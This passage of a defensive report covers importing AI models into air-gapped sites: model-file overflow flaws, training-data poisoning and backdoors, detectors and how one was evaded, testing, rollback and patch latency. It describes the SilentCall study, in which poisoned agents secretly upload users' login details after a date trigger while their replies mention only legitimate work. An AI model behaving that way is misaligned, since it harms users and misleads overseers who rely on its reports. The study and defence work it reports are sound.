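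Programs can also mishandle files that contain only data. llama.cpp, a popular program for running compressed models on modest hardware, reads a format called GGUF. It calculates how much memory a table needs by multiplying the table's dimensions. If the result is too big for the number type used to store it, it wraps around to a smaller number. GCVE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) describes a table that should need exabytes (billions of gigabytes) but gets 4 megabytes. The program then writes past the end of that space, which can let an attacker take over the computer. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) had recorded a similar overflow in the GGUF reader eight months earlier, and NVD's *CVE-2026-27940* describes another in parts of the reader's code that the first fix did not cover.

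| Program | Recorded | What a malicious model could do | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | July 2025 | Read or write outside its allotted memory | Commit 26a48ad |
| vLLM | January 2026 | Run its own Python files despite the setting | 0.14.0 |
| llama.cpp | March 2026 | Corrupt memory and possibly run code | b7824 |
| llama.cpp | March 2026 | Write at least 528 bytes past the end of its memory | b8146 |
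| vLLM | March 2026 | Run code through two supported model types | 0.18.0 |
| vLLM | June 2026 | Run code if Python was in optimised mode | 0.22.0 |

A site should therefore update its inference server before it loads a new model, and check the server's version against every known flaw, since the latest announcement may cover only one of them. It can also reject any model folder that contains Python files. If a model won't work without them, a programmer can read the code, which is usually short. A content filter can catch oversized tables by multiplying their dimensions in a number format large enough to hold the result, then comparing that result with the size of the file, since a 5-gigabyte file can't hold exabytes of data.

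The import station needs the same updates, because its scanners and converters also read untrusted files. The inference server should run under an account that can't change other systems or reach signing keys, so that an undiscovered bug does less damage.

### How few poisoned documents it takes

A backdoor in a model is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase. An attacker can create one by poisoning the model's training data, which means adding examples of the behaviour to it. The finished files contain no malicious code, and the model behaves normally in any test that doesn't include the trigger.

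Earlier work on poisoning assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models hard to attack. In 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

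The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured its effect by how much perplexity rose after the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable, and a rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled output. The models poisoned with 250 or 500 documents all ended training with rises of more than 200.

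For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens (pieces of words), or 0.00016%. At the 0.1% used in one earlier study, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length. Someone could plausibly put 250 documents on websites from which a developer is likely to collect training data. The developer would then train on them, test the model, find nothing wrong and sign it in good faith.

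The number 250 may not hold for every model. DeepSeek-R1 has about 50 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and the researchers didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the backdoor slowly weakened as they continued training the model on clean text.

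They did get a similar result for harmful behaviour when they poisoned that later training directly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack, whose success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The main finding, that adding clean data does little to weaken the attack, therefore seems fairly solid. It is still unknown how many poisoned documents it would take to plant a useful backdoor in a commercial model.

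### A backdoor that needs only a date

An attacker can't normally type a trigger into an air-gapped system, but the trigger could arrive in an imported document or be something that will happen anyway, such as a date. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents to carry out ordinary software tasks correctly until the system date reached 2026. From then on, the agents also ran a command that uploaded the user's login details. Their replies described only the legitimate work.

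The poisoned agents ran the extra command on at least 99.6% of requests with the 2026 date, and in the main test none of their replies mentioned it. Standard benchmarks were no help in detecting the backdoor, because the larger model, with 8 billion parameters, scored about the same as the original across 18 of them. The backdoor required more poisoned examples than the gibberish attack. In 161 training runs on the smaller model, it never appeared with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it became common from about 1,000.

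At an air-gapped site the upload would fail, but a command to delete files would still work. The experiment used only models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and one malicious command, and its researchers work for the company Armada. The experiment still shows why good benchmark scores and months of reliable service don't rule out a backdoor.

### What the newest detectors can find

Finding a trigger by guessing is impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take nearly 4,000 years. Detectors therefore look for side effects of the backdoor that narrow the search.

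IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, spent several years on this problem. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) compares two main approaches. Statistical checks of the weights are fast but work much less well on large models. Working backwards to find the trigger takes more computing power and was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. The programme also found that models can develop similar weaknesses by accident, for example by learning to associate cows with grass, so finding something that acts like a trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

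The IARPA report, dated 23 January 2026, calls traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models. Twelve days later, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger. It relies on three side effects:

- Backdoored models tend to repeat parts of their poisoned training data, sometimes including the trigger, when given only the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation.
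- When the trigger is present, the model concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less varied.
- Inexact versions of the trigger often work too. In some models a single token is enough, so there may be only 50,000 possibilities to try instead of trillions.

The scanner collects text that the model has memorised, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. It detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). However, 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about 20%. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and Microsoft says the scanner works less well on backdoors whose output varies, such as those that generate insecure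 code.

A scanner that looks for triggers can also miss a model that was poisoned without one. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a published trigger-finding scanner on 18 models that attackers had poisoned to give biased answers on a whole task, with no trigger. The scanner flagged none of them, and its median score was slightly lower for the poisoned models than for the clean ones. But the text it extracted from each of the 18 contained fragments of the biased content, so a person reading that raw output might have noticed a problem.

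Other methods give a reviewer clues about the trigger but don't recover all of it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), one suspect model had a backdoor set off by a deployment marker. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, although none of them set off the backdoor. A reviewer would know which subject to investigate but would still have to find the trigger's exact wording.

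*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) describes a method that is attractive for an import station because it doesn't run the suspect model. It compares a fine-tuned model (one that somebody has trained further) with the original. For each token in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on that token. Any further training affects some tokens more than others, so the method then compares the result with several clean fine-tuned models. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors across two small models.

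Khilar then built attacks on the method. When the attacker trained the model to keep the measured signal low, the method failed every time and the backdoor still worked perfectly. The method also needs a trusted original, so it can't check a new model trained from scratch, and Khilar makes no claim for models much larger than a billion parameters. Khilar cites proofs that someone who constructs the weights directly can, in certain types of network, hide a backdoor that no efficient inspection could find. Those proofs may not apply to backdoors planted through poisoned training data, which is the more likely attack on a public model.

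Detectors are therefore worth running, especially on small fine-tuned models from unfamiliar publishers. If a detector finds a trigger, the site can type it in to confirm it and should reject the model. Finding no trigger is only weak evidence that the model is clean, and weaker still for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### What rebuilding the file removes

Converting a pickle file to safetensors keeps only the tables of numbers, which removes any embedded code, much as a content filter removes macros from a document. The conversion does not change those numbers, so the model keeps everything it has learned, including any backdoor.

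Converting a pickle file to safetensors is itself risky, because the converter normally has to load the file, which gives any malicious code a chance to run. The site should do the conversion on a disposable machine with no signing keys and no connection to the inside network, and wipe that machine afterwards. A second machine, which has never opened the pickle, can check the new file's header, table names and sizes before the operator signs it. But malicious code that ran during the conversion could have altered the weights as they were written out, and the second machine's checks wouldn't detect this. It is safer to get a safetensors version from the original publisher, and most publishers of large open models provide one.

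Removing a backdoor from the weights takes further training, with uncertain results. Microsoft cites earlier Anthropic work in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that specialised training has since done better in some tests. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be sure that nothing is left. A site with good reason to think a model is poisoned should reject it rather than try to clean it.

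### What an importer can do

The most useful decision is probably which publisher to trust. A site can take a model directly from the organisation that trained it instead of using copies that strangers have modified or re-uploaded. This makes an attack like SilentCall, in which the publisher is the attacker, much less likely. It protects less against poisoned web pages, since an honest developer may have trained on them unknowingly.

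A provenance record helps with this choice by giving the model's history. An invented one might read:

```
model        plant-assistant, version 14
base model   open-model-7b, sha256 c31e...
trained by   Example Engineering, 3-9 May 2026
data         maintenance-set-7, sha256 91d0...
converted    pickle to safetensors, 12 May 2026
```

With this record, the importer can fetch the base model independently and check its hash, ask who wrote the maintenance data, and examine the conversion more closely. If a later investigation finds that "maintenance-set-7" was poisoned, the site can tell which of its models are affected. But the record contains only what its writer knew and chose to disclose, and a hash of the training data identifies the data but doesn't show that it was clean.

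A bill of materials lists what a model or program contains, along with details such as its licence, and a computer can check it automatically. Mikhalev's isolated cluster rejects any model that arrives without a signed bill of materials. Every run of its tests includes one model that the cluster must admit and six that it must reject for specific reasons. Including bad models is good practice because a broken check that lets everything through can otherwise appear to work.

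Next, the site can test the model's behaviour on an isolated machine, with its tools replaced by harmless imitations that record every call. One test SilentCall suggests is to move the system clock forward and repeat the same requests. Repeating them once for each month of the next five years takes only 60 runs and would expose a backdoor that depends on the date alone.

The other is to raise the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, because this can make a backdoor activate without its trigger. At a temperature of 1.2, the smaller poisoned agent ran the malicious command on 1.28% of requests without the trigger. An extra round of training by the attacker cut this to 0.66%, which would still give about seven cases in 1,000 requests. The tester has to inspect the recorded tool calls, because they won't appear in the model's replies.

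If the model will act as an agent, the site can also inspect each tool call before it runs. Pallakonda and colleagues used a small classifier to screen the calls and a language model to judge the most suspicious ones. Together they caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. The language model had 2 billion parameters, small enough to run inside an air gap. Every malicious call used the same command, which makes the perfect score less impressive. But this kind of monitoring doesn't require knowing the trigger or understanding the weights, so it can still help when all the earlier checks have missed something.

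### The SL5 draft's staging rule

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI developers facing the most capable state attackers, turns some of these precautions into a formal rule. It requires developers to hold all outside data in a staging area physically separate from their internal systems, where automated tools screen it for poisoning attempts, hidden instructions and other content designed to manipulate a model. Any data that fails stays in quarantine instead of entering the internal systems.

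The draft is less clear about how much people must review. Its overview describes holding all external data until it has been through automated detection and human review, but the detailed rule requires human review only for data the tools have quarantined, and lets the organisation check a sample of that data. Under that rule, a poisoned document the tools didn't flag could go in without anyone reading it.

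The draft calls robust detection of such content "an open research problem" and describes the best available defences as insufficient against sophisticated attackers. It calls for organisations to fund better detectors, and lists whether good enough ones are possible as an open question.

The screening rule covers anything a model might take as input, including training data, prompts, code, images and audio. It doesn't mention finished weights from another developer, perhaps because the draft is for companies that train their own models. A power plant or government agency importing a model would have to add weights to the list, along with the file checks and behavioural tests they need.

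Such an importer could also follow a more modest requirement in the draft and record which version of the detector screened each item. When a better detector comes out, staff can carry it in and rescan the models already accepted.

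## How is a new model version tested and put into service inside?

Once the import station releases a new model, the inside team has to install it, test whether it does the site's work better than the old one, and switch users over while keeping the ability to switch back. Much of the installation work happens outside before the drive leaves, because nobody inside can download a missing file.

### Packing everything the model needs

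Vendors' instructions usually split the work between a connected machine and the isolated network. NVIDIA's *Air-Gap Deployment* covers NIM, a line of containers that each combine an inference server with the settings for running a model. The container doesn't include the model's weights, so a site has to import both. Staff run the container on a connected machine to download the weights into a folder, then carry the folder across the gap. Inside, they start the container without any login keys for online model hubs, so that it loads everything from local storage. Cloudera's *Downloading and uploading Model Repositories for an air-gapped environment* describes a similar routine for the company's AI platform, in which an administrator downloads the model on a specially networked machine, transfers it by hand and uploads it to the storage that the inference service reads.

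One model can come in several builds, called profiles in NIM, most of which suit a particular type of GPU. The container picks one when it starts, based on the hardware it finds. DataRobot's *NVIDIA NIM air-gap deployment guide* tells staff to bring in the generic profiles plus every profile that names a GPU in their cluster. In its example, a site with one L40S and one T4 needs two generic profiles and three for the L40S. A connected site doesn't need to bring in profiles ahead of time, because the container downloads the one it picks.

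The inside network also needs its own container registry, a server that stores packaged programs and replaces the public registries. Copying a public registry's contents into a local one is called mirroring. Red Hat lists what to mirror to run one model on its OpenShift platform: software that detects the hardware, software that manages NVIDIA GPUs, the inference server, and the model itself, packaged as an image of 10 to 100 gigabytes. Staff list these in a configuration file, and a tool called oc-mirror downloads them into an archive. After someone carries the archive in, the same tool loads it into the local registry.

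According to OKD, the community version of OpenShift, oc-mirror checks that everything on the list has reached the registry. Later archives contain only new images, which keeps them small but makes each delivery depend on earlier ones. If a courier loses March's drive, April's archive may be incomplete. Oc-mirror can select content by date, so the outside team can build a replacement that covers both months.

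The check is reliable only if the list is complete. Disconnected installations of OpenShift AI, Red Hat's larger AI product, require an extra helper program that most of the company's other add-ons don't need, according to Red Hat's *OpenShift disconnected installations mirror to include all necessary images for OpenShift AI*. Zarf, an open-source packaging tool for disconnected systems, can search an application's installation files for references to images. This saves a lot of typing, but it can miss a file that a program requests only once it is running.

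Red Hat's example list includes the inference server under the label "latest", which points to a different version after each release. The outside team should give an exact version or hash instead. Otherwise, it could pack a newer version than the one it tested.

### Matching the driver to the machine

On Linux, a GPU driver has to match the kernel, the core of the operating system. NVIDIA says its standard driver container downloads files for the exact kernel running on the machine and, on some systems, the compiler version that built that kernel. A routine operating system patch changes the kernel version, so driver files from before the patch may no longer work. For some kernels, NVIDIA also supplies precompiled drivers that don't need this download.

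The inference server is also built for a minimum driver version. *Vllm:26.04-py3*, a post on NVIDIA's forum, describes a container built for driver 595.58 or later. It ran on driver 580.159.03 in a compatibility mode, but after a routine update to 580.173.02 it reported that this mode was unavailable. The container still answered requests, though not in the way its makers intended. This is one user's experience on one machine, but it suggests that a driver update can cause problems even when it brings the driver closer to the required version.

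NVIDIA created the compatibility mode for data centres that put off driver upgrades because each one needs so much testing (NVIDIA's *Forward Compatibility* lists the supported hardware). Air-gapped sites have even more reason to wait. The outside team therefore needs an up-to-date inventory of the inside machines' GPU types, firmware, drivers and kernels, and should check each update against it. Firmware updates need particular care because they can be harder to reverse than software updates.

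### What one missing file costs

DataRobot's *NIM air-gap troubleshooting* describes a container that fails to start and writes no log. To find the cause, staff have to check its requests to the storage server for "404 Not Found". In the example, the missing item is a small settings file whose name suggests it belongs to an evaluation tool, so an engineer packing the drive could easily have left it out as unnecessary.

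vLLM's *gpt-oss-120b*, a guide to running an OpenAI open-weight model on Huawei's Ascend processors, covers a similar failure. A supporting library tries to download vocabulary files and stops with an error if it can't. The remedy is to fetch two files in advance and tell the library where they are. They take up a few megabytes, while the weights in that version take up more than 200 gigabytes.

| Missing item | What staff see inside |
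|---|---|
| One settings file in a NIM profile | The container doesn't start and writes no log |
| The profile for the site's GPU | The container stops with the error "NoSuchKey" |
| NIM's saved manifest, for a model set up by its online address | The container tries to recreate the manifest online and fails |
| Two vocabulary files for gpt-oss-120b | A download error |
| Files for the running kernel | The standard driver won't install |
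| The new version number in DataRobot's settings | The system can't fetch the container |

NVIDIA suggests deleting the saved manifest to make NIM use a newer model. That works on a connected machine, but on an air-gapped one the container would not start.

A missing file is easy to replace with internet access. Inside an air-gapped network, the team has to diagnose the fault, request the file and wait for another delivery. If deliveries normally take two weeks, a 700-gigabyte model can sit unused for that long because a few megabytes are missing.

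### Rehearsing with the network cut

The outside team can find most of these faults by keeping a duplicate of the inside system, disconnecting it from the internet and installing from the archive it plans to send. The duplicate needs the same GPU type and kernel as the inside system. It should also start with empty caches, because a machine that has run the model before may still have a file that the archive lacks.

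Big Bang, a US Department of Defense project that packages software for military systems, adopted this approach after finding a gap in its own testing. Its *Air Gap Implementation and Testing* acknowledged that the developers didn't check whether a bundle contained everything it needed. They planned to pack each release with Zarf on a connected system, then install it in a cloud network with no internet connection and confirm that everything was present and worked.

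A rehearsal also reveals programs that keep trying to connect to the internet. A user's log in *Setting up vLLM in an airgapped environment* shows the inference server repeatedly failing to fetch a file list online. The advice in the thread is to give vLLM the path to a local folder instead of the model's public name, and to turn on a setting that stops it from looking online.

Vendors' instructions contain mistakes too. A Red Hat (2025) tutorial on testing a model in a disconnected cluster lists three container images to bring in, but its configuration file copies only two. A later step uses the third to move the model's files into storage. Red Hat notes that another image would work, but the site would need to have one already. The tutorial also sends its speed test to a different service name from the one it set up. An engineer could fix both mistakes in minutes during a rehearsal.

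Staff should also read the example commands. vLLM's command for gpt-oss-120b loads the model from an online hub and allows Python files supplied with a model to run. An importer who ran it unchanged would turn off one of the main protections against malicious model folders.

### Testing the model on the site's own work

The last step in Red Hat's installation guide is to ask the model "What is AI?" and check that the answer is in a valid format. This confirms that the server works, but almost any model would pass. A better second test is a public benchmark with a known result. For example, vLLM's published score for gpt-oss-120b is 89.5% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. If the same model scored 80% inside the air gap under the same conditions, the site should suspect its settings or a faulty conversion before the model itself.

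Speed needs a separate test. GuideLLM, the tool in Red Hat's tutorial, comes with its own text, so it can run without outside data. It uses the model's tokenizer to count tokens correctly and can simulate up to 100 simultaneous requests. It measures delays and throughput, but not the quality of the answers.

To test a new model's quality, a site needs many questions from its own work, with answers that its experts have agreed on. In *Aletheia*, Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026) tested an offline diagnostic assistant for clinics in sub-Saharan Africa on ten cases. Its first diagnosis was right in eight, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval was 49% to 94%. The same 80% on 300 questions would give an interval of about 75% to 84%. The cases also came from the templates that produced much of the training data, which probably raised the assistant's score. A site should keep its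 test questions out of anything it uses to adapt a model.

Staff who look only at the total score can miss new errors, even with a large test. In the Raspberry Pi experiment, the two larger models tied at 75 out of 100, but Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found that each was right on 16 questions that the other got wrong. Replacing one with the other would introduce 16 new errors without changing the score. An expert should read those 16 answers before approving the switch, since one might concern a safety procedure.

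Some rules shouldn't depend on the model. Aletheia screens questions with ordinary code before the model runs, and refuses requests such as those for children's drug doses. The code made no mistakes on 21 test questions, and replacing the model can't weaken it. A site that relies on written instructions to the model for such rules has to test them again with every new version.

### Running both versions, then switching

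Tests written in advance miss some requests that real users make. To look for these, the site can send each user request to both the old and new models but show users only the old model's answers. If the new model can use tools, it should keep using the imitation tools from its security tests during this trial.

The usual next step is to move a small share of users to the new version. This works well for a cloud company with millions of requests, but an isolated site may have very few. Suppose a site gets 500 requests a day and the new model makes a serious mistake in one out of every 1,000 answers. The site would need about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing that mistake at least once. It would reach that number in 60 days if it moved a tenth of its users to the new model, or in six days if it sent every request to both models. That is too many pairs of answers for people to read,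 so a program has to pick out the pairs that disagree most.

Running two models at once requires enough memory for both, but the Bonn hospital's DeepSeek-R1 filled all eight GPUs of its server. A site without room for both can record a week of requests, take the old model offline over a weekend and replay the requests through the new one.

Switching to the new version can be simple because NVIDIA and Red Hat both let staff choose the name under which a server offers its model. If applications request "plant-assistant", staff can run version 14 under a trial name and later rename it "plant-assistant". They should move one group of users first, ideally people who know the work well enough to spot a bad answer.

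### Keeping a way back

The old version has to stay inside because nobody can fetch it again quickly. OKD's mirroring tool helps by keeping old images until staff tell it to delete them. Even then, it removes only the registry's record of an image, and a separate clean-up frees the space. Two 700-gigabyte models need 1.4 terabytes of storage, which costs little compared with the GPUs.

Red Hat's *Disconnected environments* warns that the local registry must be at least as reliable as the production system, because even moving a program to another machine may fail if the registry is unavailable. A rollback could fail for the same reason, so the site should practise rolling back before it has to.

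Restoring the old weights may not be enough to return to an earlier model version. The old model may also need its earlier inference server, prompts and driver, and an old document index needs the embedding model that built it. Staff should therefore save all of these together as one version, along with the settings that passed the acceptance tests.

Rollback also conflicts with the protection against rollback attacks. If version 14 performs badly, the site's checks may block the installation of version 13 because its number is lower. The operator can keep 13 installed and ready to activate, or sign the old files again as version 15. Before returning to 13 either way, the operator has to check that it doesn't contain a security flaw that 14 fixed.

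### Finding and reporting faults without telemetry

A cloud provider can collect reports of crashes and slow answers from all its customers, and may fix a fault before most of them notice it. Behind an air gap, this information stays inside unless someone sends it out. The developer might never learn that a release fails on one type of GPU, or that users have gone back to searching manuals by hand.

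The site can do its own monitoring. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis recommend logging locally, for each answer, the knowledge pack's version, the retrieval scores, the cited passages and whether the system declined to reply. An investigator can then work out what information the model had when it answered. Someone inside still has to read the logs and look for patterns, which a cloud customer leaves largely to the provider.

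Sending a log to the vendor is harder because even a technical line can reveal a lot. DataRobot's sample error contains a time, an internal server name, a network address and the model's name. Users' questions may be far more sensitive. It is usually safer to write a new report containing the version numbers, the error message and an invented prompt that causes the same fault. A reviewer can read this report and approve it for release on paper or disc. A plant with an outward diode could send filtered logs automatically if its rules allow it.

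The outside team then tries to reproduce the fault on the twin it used for rehearsals. If it can't, it has only slow options left, such as sending in an engineer with the right clearance or exchanging several rounds of questions through the reviewer.

### Choosing the smallest update that will do

Not every problem needs new weights. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis compare the things a site can update:

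| Update | Size | Can people review it? | How to withdraw it | Suitable for an air gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model weights | Gigabytes | No | Return to an earlier version | Marginal |
| Adapter | Megabytes | No | Remove that adapter | Possible |
| Knowledge pack | Depends on the documents | Documents yes, index no | Remove that pack | Yes |
| Knowledge-graph update | Small to medium | Partly | Remove that update | Yes |
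| Prompts and policies | Kilobytes | Yes | Remove that bundle | Yes |

These ratings are the researchers' judgement. "Marginal" seems a little harsh for full weights, since a site that imports a model twice a year can manage the transfer. The ratings for prompts may be too favourable. Anyone can read a one-sentence instruction, but it can change thousands of answers in ways a reader wouldn't predict, so a new prompt needs the same acceptance tests as a new model.

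An adapter is easy to remove, but it works only with the base weights it was trained on, so replacing the base model means retraining every adapter. Knowledge packs still work with a new base model as long as the embedding model stays the same. If a maintenance procedure changes, a new pack is the obvious fix. New weights make sense when the model can't do the task even when given the right documents.

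### GE Vernova's assistant at two gas power plants

*Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes a system whose most frequent update probably never has to cross the air gap. Fu and Gabriel work for GE Vernova, which makes power plant equipment. Their assistant helps engineers find out why a plant has tripped, or shut itself down to avoid damage. Part of the answer is in the control logic, a network of tens of thousands of small operations that decide, among other things, when to shut the plant down. Tracing a signal through this network by hand can take hours.

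Site policies keep operating data inside the plant, so the application, the language model and a graph database run on one on-site server. The graph records which signals feed which operations. At one plant, the graph covers seven controllers and has 221,406 nodes and 402,240 connections. A program on a laptop builds it in under 30 seconds from a table that GE Vernova's engineering software exports.

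An engineer might ask what causes a particular alarm signal. The system works through the question as follows:

1. Fixed rules match it to one of eight supported types. If they can't, the language model picks a type or marks the question as unsupported.
2. Ordinary code looks up the names. One block name appears in more than 150 places in a single controller, so the system asks the engineer which one is meant instead of guessing.
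3. Ordinary code follows the connections in the graph, within fixed limits.
4. The model explains the result in plain language. It can't change the graph that the engineer sees.

In an earlier version, the model planned the search itself. Fu and Gabriel compared the two designs on 40 questions, asking each question three times. The fixed design scored 94% for correctness, against 85% for the earlier one, and cut the median wait from 14.2 to 4.8 seconds. It also retrieved the same results each time they repeated a question. The accuracy figures are only a rough guide, because a program generated the questions from templates around one alarm and another language model marked the answers. The consistency is more convincing because it follows from the design.

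An acceptance test on a small sample can overstate a model's accuracy, as the team's first prototype showed. It used a vision model to read the control logic from a 6,979-page PDF. The model got 75% of the equations exactly right on a sample of 100 pages, but only 36% on the full document. The team then learned from the plant's control engineers that the engineering software could export the same information directly.

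Whenever a plant's control logic changes, staff make a new export and rebuild the whole graph as a new version, so that it never mixes records from two configurations. An engineer can then trace an answer to the configuration behind it. The rebuild is so quick that there is little reason to patch the old graph. However, the paper doesn't explain what prompts a rebuild or how the system would detect a missed one. With an outdated graph, the system would still give clear and consistent answers about logic that the plant no longer runs.

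GE Vernova validated the assistant on internal test systems before installing it. At the plants, it can read from the alarm server and the historian but can't write to the control system. The researchers also replayed a real trip from October 2025. The graph pointed to a mismatch between a valve's commanded and measured positions, and archived readings showed that the command had fallen from 100 to 40 while the valve stayed near 97. Past incidents like this make good acceptance tests because engineers already know the cause. Site policies stop the plants from sending usage data to a central service, so the paper has no figures on whether engineers work faster or the plants run more reliably.

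Fu and Gabriel don't report how a new language model, inference server or version of the application gets into either plant, who approves it, what tests it must pass or how staff would restore the previous version. Their design should make a model change less risky, since a new model couldn't alter the graph or the way the code searches it, but the model could still misread a question or explain the result badly. In the paper's example, the model describes the signal L14HT as a "high-temperature condition", which is probably wrong, because GE normally uses 14 for signals about shaft speed. An engineer who knew the turbine would notice the error, so such an engineer should grade the acceptance test.

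## How long do updates take, and what does the delay cost?

Updates reach an isolated network later than connected ones. Update latency is the time from the release of a fix or model outside the network to its use inside. While a site waits for a security patch, an attacker may exploit the flaw. An old model usually keeps working as well as before, but until a new one arrives, staff miss the chance to do better or faster work with it.

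### Where the time goes

Most isolated sites collect updates in batches, because every delivery takes up approvers, couriers and testers. A fix first waits for the next batch to close, then goes through the same steps as everything else in it. These are invented but plausible figures for a well-run site:

| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Approval | 2 |
| Downloading, checking signatures and scanning outside | 1 |
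| Transfer | 1 |
| Scanning and quarantine at the import station | 3 |
| Testing inside | 2 |
| Installation | 1 |
| Total | 10 |

The transfer takes only one of the ten days, so a faster data diode or drive would save very little.

Suppose a batch closes every T days and the steps after that take d days. A fix that comes out just before the batch closes hardly waits at all, and one that comes out just after waits almost T days. If releases come at random times, the average wait is T/2, so the mean latency is T/2 + d and the longest is T + d. With d = 10, the results are:

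| Batches | Mean latency | Longest latency |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly (T = 90) | 55 days | 100 days |
| Monthly (T = 30) | 25 days | 40 days |
| Weekly (T = 7) | 13.5 days | 17 days |
| Daily (T = 1) | 10.5 days | 11 days |

Moving from quarterly to monthly batches shortens the average wait for an update by 30 days, and moving from monthly to weekly shortens it by another 11.5. Daily batches would save only three more days and require seven times as many deliveries. A site that already has weekly batches should try to shorten the other ten days of the delay instead.

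The model assumes that release dates are unrelated to the site's schedule, which often isn't true. Microsoft publishes most of its patches on the second Tuesday of the month, so a site can shorten the wait at no cost by closing its monthly batch soon after that date. A batch that closes the day before the release leaves the patches waiting about four weeks, while one that closes two days after it leaves them waiting two days.

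It also assumes that d stays the same however often batches leave. With weekly batches, each one starts before the last has finished, so the site needs enough people to approve one while testing another. Otherwise a queue builds up and the real delay grows.

Finally, the model leaves out failed batches. If one batch in ten fails, for example because a file is missing, and its contents have to wait for the next, the mean latency rises by ten days with quarterly batches but by less than a day with weekly ones.

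### How quickly attackers use new flaws

Google's threat researchers estimate that the average time between a patch's release and the first exploitation of the flaw it fixes fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day by 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* puts the latest figure at −7 days, which means that attackers on average start exploiting a flaw a week before the patch is released.

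In 2018, quarterly batches with a mean latency of 55 days would have arrived just before the average first attack. No schedule can beat an average of −7 days, which means the first attack came a week before the patch was released. But such an average covers only exploited flaws, and a few that attackers used secretly for months can lower it a lot. The first attack also tends to hit few victims, so a patch that arrives after it can still prevent most of the harm.

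Rapid7 counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before. The doubling is worrying, but 146 is a tiny share of the tens of thousands of flaws published each year. A site that could identify those few would have far fewer updates to install urgently.

Operators can have less than a working day to patch the worst flaws. On 17 July 2026, WordPress, a widely used program for running websites, released an emergency patch for a flaw that let anyone take over a standard installation without a password. Attackers were exploiting the flaw about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) describes how WordPress turned on forced automatic updates for the affected versions. Forced updates are probably the best remedy for a connected website, but an air-gapped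 server can't receive them.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP, a programming language, runs about 70% of websites. Isolated sites may use it too, since MediaWiki, a popular program for internal reference pages, is written in it. In 2024 researchers found worrying bugs in PHP but couldn't work out how to exploit them, so the bugs stayed unfixed. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the security company Calif used AI to develop working attacks in 2026. The models came from OpenAI, according to Tredger (2026) in *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call*.

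The PHP Foundation then spent months arranging for the largest web hosts to get fixes before the public release. Poireault (2026) reports in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* that details leaked a day early, but Whittaker judges that the secrecy largely held. Several of the dates below come from *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) by GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy servers to attract attackers.

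| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 October | PHP's maintainers reserve identification numbers for the two flaws |
| 17 October | Amazon records the first attempt to exploit them |
| 20 October | Details leak |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fixes |
| 26 October | CISA adds both flaws to its list of those known to be exploited |
| 28 October | An attack on one of GreyNoise's decoy servers succeeds for the first time |

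On average, a site with a ten-day pipeline would have installed the fixes around 3 November if it batched updates weekly, around 15 November if monthly, and around 15 December if quarterly. All three dates are later than the first successful attack on GreyNoise's servers.

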